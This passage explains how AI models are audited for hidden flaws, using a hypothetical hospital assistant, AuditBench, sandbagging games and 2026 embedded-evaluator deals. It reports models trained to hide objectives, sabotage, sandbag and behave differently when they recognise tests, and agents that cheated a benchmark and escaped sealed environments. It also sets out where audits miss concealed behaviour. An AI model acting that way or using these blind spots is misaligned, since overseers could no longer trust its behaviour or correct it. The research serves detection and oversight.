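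The check for side effects was much weaker. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected a method only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for one of these scores fell entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70 per cent, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a model could lose up to about 12 points and still pass.

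Many models did lose ability within that limit. Their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The mathematics score of the model trained against reward hacking fell by 10 points. Chen and colleagues say that their check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that ability is unchanged. After such training, a hospital's assistant might more often ignore an instruction to put allergies at the top of every summary.

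The main experiments also dealt with one failure at a time. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any solution that made one failure significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested. The best solution closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

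### Knowing what to remove

All these experiments began with some idea of the problem. The automated researchers needed benchmarks for each failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a failure nobody knows how to measure. Wang and colleagues already knew that their models were misaligned and had a set of questions that elicited the misaligned behaviour.

The researchers did try part of the search without those questions, comparing the models' activations only on the bad training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most. Someone reading that list might have noticed them, but they still needed the questions to confirm which features caused the misaligned answers.

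SHIFT requires less advance knowledge. The person reading the features doesn't have to suspect beforehand that gender is involved, but must recognise it as a problem when they see it.

### How to test that the rest is unchanged

A hospital could start by running the original and edited versions of the interaction checker on the same cases. Suppose each version gets 850 of 1,000 past prescriptions right, but the edit makes 30 right verdicts wrong and 30 wrong verdicts right. The estimated change in accuracy is zero, and its standard error is √60 / 1,000, or about 0.8 percentage points. The hospital can be 95 per cent confident that accuracy has not fallen by more than about 1.3 points. Testing the two versions on different sets of 1,000 prescriptions would only have ruled out a fall of more than about 2.6 points.

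The hospital should decide in advance how large a fall it would accept, and require evidence that the real fall is smaller. The check on the automated researchers instead let a method pass unless there was strong evidence of harm, so a smaller test would make it easier for a method to pass.

The patients at risk can also change without this showing in the overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of the prescriptions involve newly licensed drugs, and the original checker got 55 of them right. If 20 of the 30 new errors are in this group and none of the gains are, the edited checker's accuracy on these drugs is 35 per cent, down from 55. A pharmacist should therefore read the verdicts that changed, and the hospital should compare the two versions separately for each function and each important group of patients. A language model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so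 engineers should run the original twice to see how many verdicts change without any edit.

Engineers could check for behaviours that the hospital's usual tests don't cover by using prompts designed to give each one a chance to appear, as in the cross-effect matrix. They could also look for early signs inside the model. When Wang and colleagues made only 5 per cent of the training examples bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. If a supplier saw a similar rise after an update, it would have reason to test the assistant more thoroughly before the hospital's doctors used it again.

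## Can auditors find behaviours that a model hides?

An engineer who edits a model can check only for behaviours that she thinks to test. A hidden behaviour is harder to find because nobody has told the auditor what it is, and asking the model doesn't reveal it. Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends one manufacturer's drugs whenever the user is a junior doctor, and gives sound advice to everyone else. If the hospital knew this, it could switch off the treatment suggestions and keep the summaries. It could commission an audit to look for hidden behaviours, but would want to know how often auditors find them.

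Audits of ordinary models can't provide this figure. If an auditor reports three faults in a commercial model, nobody knows whether the model had three or thirty. Researchers therefore measure auditors with an auditing game, which has three steps:

1. One team, often called the red team, trains a model to have a particular flaw.
2. Auditors who don't know what the flaw is, or in some games whether there is one, investigate the model within a fixed limit of time or effort.
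3. The auditors state their conclusions, and the red team compares them with the truth.

Because the red team knows what it planted, it can calculate the share of flaws that the auditors found.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in March 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. One technique from the 2025 study was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it withholds when it answers as an assistant.

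Four teams are too few to establish a success rate. With three successes in four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The researchers couldn't repeat the game with the same people, because an auditor who has learned the answer can't look for it again.

### Automated auditors

An AI agent can play the hidden-objective game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an investigator agent, a language model that chooses its own questions and tools over a long investigation. The agent could chat with the model being audited, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts.

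The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Parallel runs help because different agents may start with different ideas, but someone still has to recognise which idea is right. If ten independent agents each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but they would also produce many wrong reports.

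Anthropic found that winning this game depended mainly on using interpretability tools and searching the training data. A hospital's auditor would rarely have access to such tools or data. The researchers had also used the game while developing the agent, so its score may be higher than it would be on an unfamiliar model.

A different agent held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

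### A human and an agent together

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) showed the value of that human reader in a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the five models.

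He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared when it combined the notes. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.07. The harmless models also behaved erratically at times, so a difference that small would not identify a saboteur. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

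The saboteurs also damaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the game easier than the researchers had intended. But the game was also harder because even the harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. If the harmless versions had behaved as well as the released models, the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself.

### A benchmark of 56 models

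Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours so that they could compare auditing tools on more than a few models. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, which range from mild ones, such as flattering the user, to more serious ones, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models in the main tests are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

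The researchers planted each behaviour in four models. Two learned it from documents that described it, and two from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all four not to admit the behaviour, with stronger training for one model in each pair.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A second language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so the success rate for each set comes from 896 audits.

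Allowing an auditor ten guesses is generous, because a hospital that received ten suspicions, at most one of them about the planted behaviour, would have to investigate them all. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The table shows the effect of adding some of the tools.

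| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A batch of replies whose opening words another model had written | 51.6% |
| A batch of messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| A batch of raw texts that the model continued, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Replies from the model while steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

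The three best tools are all black-box. In each, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and gives the agent every response. When the agent had the same three techniques but had to write each prompt itself, it succeeded in 34.5 to 35.0 per cent of audits, no better than with ordinary chat. The advantage therefore came from the batches of prompts. Some of these techniques require more than a normal chat window, so a hospital might have to ask the supplier for access, though not for the model's weights.

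White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly not to admit it. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9 per cent with the five white-box tools and 40.2 per cent with ordinary chat. This is modest evidence of a benefit, because there were only 14 such models and the figure for ordinary chat has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. On the models trained more strongly not to admit their behaviour, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average. Activation oracles were among the most useful white-box tools.

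How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the auditor's tools. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to admit their behaviour. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

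The raw-text tool had the best overall success rate, at 58 per cent, but it worked much better on models that had learned from documents than on those that had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits of the two kinds of model that had learned from documents, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent for the others. This may be because the tool asks a model to continue a document, which is close to what the first group did in training. Nobody knows which group a future commercial model would resemble.

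### When an agent has the evidence and misses the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could ask a model to continue raw text, they never did. When they could write the opening of the model's reply, they often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

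Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. This helped the agent find some behaviours but made it miss others more often. With Petri, it identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with ordinary chat, but it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

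The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

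The same tool can succeed when its output suggests a question that the agent knows how to ask. Some models were unduly sceptical of laws to regulate AI. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits of one such model. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features about regulation and government led it to ask for the model's opinions on AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the batch tools.

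Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar gap when their agents tried to predict ordinary behaviour. A hospital choosing an auditor should therefore ask how many planted behaviours the auditor found with a tool, and give less weight to impressive examples of the tool's output.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This would mislead anyone who uses the test to judge what the model can do, such as a government checking whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

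In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues reported a game in which auditors tried to identify which of five models were underperforming on purpose, or "sandbagging". The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, according to an informal summary by two of the researchers, Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*. Even in a later phase, when the auditors could train the models further, they had no reliable way to tell which ones were sandbagging.

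Five models give only a rough measure, but the result contrasts sharply with the game with overt saboteurs, in which an experienced auditor classified all five models correctly. The two games also differed in their auditors, models and tasks, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of concealment.

*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that ran the game, concludes that current methods may be insufficient to detect sandbagging reliably. It adds that the planted behaviour may differ from real sandbagging. A model that was actually trying to deceive its testers would probably need to reason about when to underperform, and auditors might be able to detect that reasoning.

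### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Auditing games are informative only if planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Commercial models develop flaws while training on a vast range of material, so those flaws may leave much fainter signs.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong support for this objection. They examined 33 model organisms, 20 of which they had trained themselves, and compared each one with the original model. Both models read the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, the researchers calculated the average difference between their activations:

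δ = average of (h_after − h_before).

They then translated δ into the words it most resembled and used it to steer the model's answers to unrelated questions. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about cake.

The researchers gave these results to an agent and allowed it five exchanges with the models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the model organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges. Both agents did worse on the details. The agent with the results gave a largely complete description for only 30 per cent of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1 per cent.

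The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever the text is about. When the researchers removed this constant signal, the models did worse on the narrow training data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. The traces largely disappeared when the training also included unrelated text. They were faint or absent in models given the broad training that turns a language model into a general chat assistant.

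A tool that reads such traces may therefore do well in auditing games but badly on the hospital's assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely. The same caution applies to natural language autoencoders, which have helped agents trace a planted set of habits to its source.

Planting a flaw in a model can also cause unintended damage. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their first models kept writing past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

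### Damaged models can be harder to audit

Unrealistic models don't always make auditing look easier. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a model organism should show the planted behaviour under the intended conditions, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and produce reasoning and activations that don't obviously differ from the original's. All 11 earlier studies they reviewed had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully measured either of the other two properties.

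The researchers applied these checks to two existing collections of models. In one, small models followed a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retained 85.7 per cent of the original model's conversational ability, but their reasoning scored only 46.7 per cent on a scale where 100 means a judge cannot distinguish it from the original's. Some answered only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked, so an auditor learned very little by questioning them.

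The researchers retrained 80 of these models with a method that did less damage, then applied the logit lens, a tool that shows which words are already likely at an intermediate layer of the model. Its results improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. In the second collection, of 19 models, the correlation between the tool's success and the models' general knowledge was 0.76. In both collections, the behaviour tended to be harder to read in more damaged models.

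An auditing score from a poorly made model organism can thus be too high if the training left an obvious trace, or too low if the training damaged the model's ability to explain itself or made its activations harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that scores can be too low is only correlational. They suggest that researchers report all three checks, so that readers can judge how closely a model organism resembles a model that people might use.

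### Hidden biases in clinical models

Wang and colleagues also made a set of models whose flaws a hospital might plausibly meet. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases:

- It diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily if the patient was a woman.
- It preferred aggressive treatment if the patient was young.
- It chose a low dose if the patient was Asian.

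They trained the models only on the biased answers and left their written reasoning as it was. An auditing agent then examined 163 versions, three times each. It began with ten of the model's biased answers, which is more help than most auditors would have. It could also ask further questions or request readings from inside the model. A judge scored the agent's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

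The agent was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias.

Much of the variation depended on whether the bias appeared in the models' reasoning. The researchers measured how often the reasoning behind a biased answer explicitly used the patient's sex, age or race. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the agent's success with only black-box access. Biases that appear in the reasoning are fairly easy to find, but the hospital has more reason to worry about hidden ones.

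More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical knowledge showed more signs of it in both their reasoning and their activations. Among models with the gender bias, those that had kept more of their conversational ability showed fewer signs of it in their activations. Raising or lowering an auditor's score by a fixed amount therefore can't correct for the damage from training.

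Once someone suspects a particular bias, measuring it is much easier. The researchers did this with two sets of questions that differed only in whether the relevant trait was present:

effect of the trait = share of biased answers with it − share without it.

Suppose a pharmacist gives the assistant 100 cases with an Asian patient and the same 100 cases without any mention of ethnicity. If it chooses too low a dose in 74 of the first set and 20 of the second, mentioning that the patient is Asian raises the error rate by 54 percentage points. She can measure this without access to the model's internals. To test the effect of age, she would have to choose cases in which doctors agree that age should make no difference, since it often affects treatment for good reasons.

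### What auditors find and what they miss

Auditors most reliably find behaviours that appear in nearly every conversation. In ordinary chat with AuditBench models, the auditing agent readily found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. The models showed these behaviours to the auditor, though they didn't admit to them.

Behaviours that depend on the situation are much easier to miss. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary chat often failed to reveal one model's loyalty to Russia. It also often missed the messages about AI welfare that another model inserted only when the context suggested it was generating training data. A third model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this until it had the model write messages in the user's place. Many of the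 invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies. It then succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, both of which had been trained less strongly against admitting the behaviour.

Hidden behaviours are hard to find partly because random testing is likely to miss rare ones. If a behaviour appears in half of all conversations, five conversations have a 97 per cent chance of including it. If it appears in one conversation in a thousand, even 100 conversations have less than a 10 per cent chance, and the auditor must still recognise it when it appears. An agent that Anthropic built to design tests had similar trouble, even though it was told which behaviour to look for. It could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of its runs, and its failures were concentrated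 in a few subtle or rare behaviours.

Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect, because an honest but less capable model could produce the same poor result. One wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model could have given a better one, whereas a single conversation may be enough to show that a model flatters its users.

The hospital can improve its chances by telling auditors which situations matter to it. The auditors could ask the assistant the same treatment question while posing as a junior doctor, a consultant and a pharmacist, and vary the patient's sex, race and insurance. They could also change which manufacturer makes each drug. These comparisons would probably reveal the bias towards one company's products, which an auditor who always wrote as a consultant would never see.

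## What may a user believe after a clean audit?

Suppose the auditors make all these comparisons and find no bias towards any manufacturer. The hospital then has some reason to trust the treatment suggestions more. How much more depends on how likely the bias was before the audit and how often such an audit would miss it.

### How far does a clean result lower the risk?

Let p be the probability of a flaw before the audit. The detection rate d is the chance that the auditors find the flaw if the model has it, and the false-alarm rate a is the chance that they report it in a model that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has the flaw despite a clean audit is

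p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

Suppose the flaw has a prior probability of 10 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. AuditBench gives two possible detection rates: 58 per cent, the success rate of its best tool, and 22.2 per cent, the average across all tools on its hardest models. The table applies these rates to 10,000 imaginary models, 1,000 of which have the flaw.

| | Audit that finds 58% of flaws | Audit that finds 22.2% of flaws |
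|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that pass | 420 | 778 |
| Sound models that pass | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Share of passing models that have the flaw | 4.7% | 8.3% |

The stronger audit roughly halves the risk, while the weaker one barely changes it. To bring the risk below 1 per cent, a single audit would have to find the flaw about 91 per cent of the time. Three clean audits of the stronger kind would also be enough, or about twelve of the weaker kind, but only if each had an independent chance of finding the flaw. A second auditor who sends the same sort of prompts as the first will probably miss the same things.

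These figures are only illustrative. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in every model, so they did not measure false alarms. They also used 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools, so the tools may do worse on unfamiliar flaws.

The prior matters as much as the audit. With the stronger audit, someone whose prior is 1 per cent ends at 0.4 per cent, and someone whose prior is 50 per cent ends at 31 per cent. Two people can therefore read the same clean report and reasonably disagree about whether to use the model.

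The result can also differ greatly between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found one planted behaviour in 60 of 64 audits and another in only 17. If the hospital's auditor had those detection rates, a clean result would lower the risk of the first behaviour from 10 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but would lower the same initial risk of the second only to 7.9 per cent. The hospital should therefore ask for a separate detection rate for each behaviour it cares about.

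### Behaviours that nobody asked about

A clean audit doesn't change the probability of a behaviour that the auditors never tested for. They can't list every behaviour to test, because the model may do something that nobody has imagined. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some flaws that no auditor could feasibly detect.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two incidents in 2026 that show how far a model's behaviour can stray from what its developer intended. OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models left test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into other organisations' real systems. A hospital auditing a model's medical advice would have had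 no reason to test for either behaviour.

Some behaviours take far more effort to elicit than others, even when auditors know what to look for. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, divided the Hugging Face attack into four steps and rebuilt each in simplified form. An automated auditor elicited all four behaviours from a public model, but most of the effort went into the second step, in which an agent asks other agents for help. Letting the auditor learn from earlier attempts cut the computing needed for an 80 per cent chance of success on this step by a factor of 2.2. A clean report should therefore include how much effort the auditors made.

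### Models that recognise a test

An auditor has to assume that a model behaves in the audit as it will on the ward, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently. Apollo Research tests AI models for attempts to undermine their developers' control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

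Suppose the assistant favours one manufacturer in 10 per cent of conversations with junior doctors, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of an auditor's 50 conversations as tests, the auditor has a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing the bias at least once. If it recognises four out of five, the bias appears in only 2 per cent of conversations, and the chance drops to 64 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent.

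Longer testing doesn't help if the assistant recognises every test. Finding no failures in 3,000 tests would normally put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent, but in this case the hospital would have learned nothing about how the assistant behaves on the wards.

Auditors have two partial remedies. With white-box access, they can check the model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test without saying so, and give less weight to clean answers that come with such signs. They can also study records of real work, where there was no test to recognise. The hospital could let its auditors read a sample of past conversations between the assistant and its doctors, with patients' details removed. But the auditors couldn't choose the questions, so the sample might contain few of the situations that worry them.

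### New uses and later updates

A clean audit covers the conditions in which the auditors worked. If they wrote their tests only in English and the hospital then opens a clinic where staff write notes in Spanish, the audit doesn't cover that distribution shift. Even an excellent detection rate for English notes may be weak evidence about Spanish ones.

Connecting the model to other software can have a similar effect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a simple chat may still enable harm in a system that chains many actions together. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low. If the hospital lets the assistant send orders straight to the pharmacy, it should ask for an audit of the whole system.

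The model itself may also change. Suppose the stronger audit has lowered the risk to 4.7 per cent, and each later update has a 2 per cent chance of introducing the flaw and never removes it. After k updates the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.047) × 0.98ᵏ.

After three updates it is about 10.3 per cent, slightly higher than before the audit. Without the audit it would have been about 15 per cent, so the audit was still worth having, but the hospital can no longer rely on the figure in the report.

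Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment on which each finding depends, and to withdraw or downgrade the finding when any of these changes materially. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should count as material. Under their proposal, auditors would review a company's management perhaps once or twice a year and again after each major release or serious incident, and would monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between.

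A customer may not know that a model has been changed. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that both a model's developer and a platform that hosts it can add rules without announcing them. Their method puts the same questions to the suspect model and to a group of models from other providers. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how far the suspect model's answers are from the others on average, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

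The hospital could use a simpler version of this idea. It could save the audited model's answers to a few hundred questions, put the same questions to the assistant every month, and look for differences larger than those between two runs of the same version. Such a difference would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show that the model had become worse. The check needs only black-box access, but it would miss a change that affected only the answers to other questions.

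### How much access do auditors need?

Two 2024 papers give different assessments of how much auditors can learn from outputs alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and stresses its advantages: auditors can easily send a system many questions, the method works for any kind of model, and the answers show how the system really behaves. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

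Later results support parts of both. The best tools in AuditBench needed no access to the model's internals. But Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors cannot check some claims from outside. For example, they need a version of the model with its safeguards removed to find out how much harm it could do if those safeguards failed. To check whether the company followed its own rules, they need internal documents, incident reports and conversations with staff.

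The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, including whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

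### What access did auditors get in 2026?

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and can see much of what its own staff see.

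In October, Anthropic began working with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members have nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four assessors the company named in November: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in detail, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises Apollo's.

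| Evaluator and company | Extent of access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of the company's own risk team | No company veto over the risk analysis |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models, periods and staff | OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

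Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a lot, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public won't.

Critics think OpenAI has offered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find what they would otherwise miss. OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements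 over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge.

According to a statement by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers of the report would not learn what the missing information was.

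### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the companies they assess and avoid relying on any one client for much of their income. Payment should never depend on the findings. Even then, an auditor may fear that an unfavourable report will lose it future work, so Brundage and colleagues want the industry to look urgently for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited company.

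Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies vary across the 2026 arrangements. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm it has appointed as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

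Goodfire will study models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for the findings. This work may well make the models safer, but it's closer to expert help with debugging than to an audit outsiders could rely on.

Financial auditing offers a possible model for stronger oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States set up a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. Under the voluntary accord, the AI companies still largely decide what outsiders may see and publish.

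### Assurance levels

The word "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to years of supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell which kind they are getting.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to elicit, and any deliberate concealment |
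| 2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, records and staff | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; full access, with inspections of hardware and premises | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

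In January 2026, they thought level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

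Current arrangements don't fit neatly into the scheme. Transluce's six weeks suggest level 1, but its staff will also read many records of earlier training runs, which the scheme counts as level 2 access.

A level shows the hospital how far the auditors could look and how much they had to take on trust, but it doesn't give a detection rate. An auditor with complete access may still fail to recognise a flaw, as the AuditBench agents did when a tool had already shown them the evidence.

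### What should an audit statement specify?

To decide when to rely on a clean audit, the hospital needs to know which behaviour, model version and conditions it covers, what access and methods the auditors had, and how often they would have found the flaw if it were present. The second column of the table shows what the hospital's own auditor might write. The third compares these items with what Transluce has announced about its pilot.

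| Item | Possible statement to the hospital | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Recommends one manufacturer's drugs without a medical reason | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Version | The model installed on 1 March, with its current instructions and tools | A handful of models, with public results only on released ones |
| Conditions | Questions in English from users posing as junior doctors, consultants and pharmacists on adult wards | Transluce will document the conditions under which it worked |
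| Access | Black-box only | Raw chains of thought and selected tests; Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined |
| Method | 2,000 pairs of questions that differ only in the user's role or the drug's manufacturer | A review of OpenAI's tests, with some of Transluce's own |
| Detection rate | Found the bias in 12 of 20 copies with a planted bias, with one false alarm in 20 sound copies | None announced |

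The pilot will assess OpenAI's tests more than the models themselves. A very favourable report could therefore be a reason to give OpenAI's own clean results more weight, but even then it would not show that a model is free of deception.

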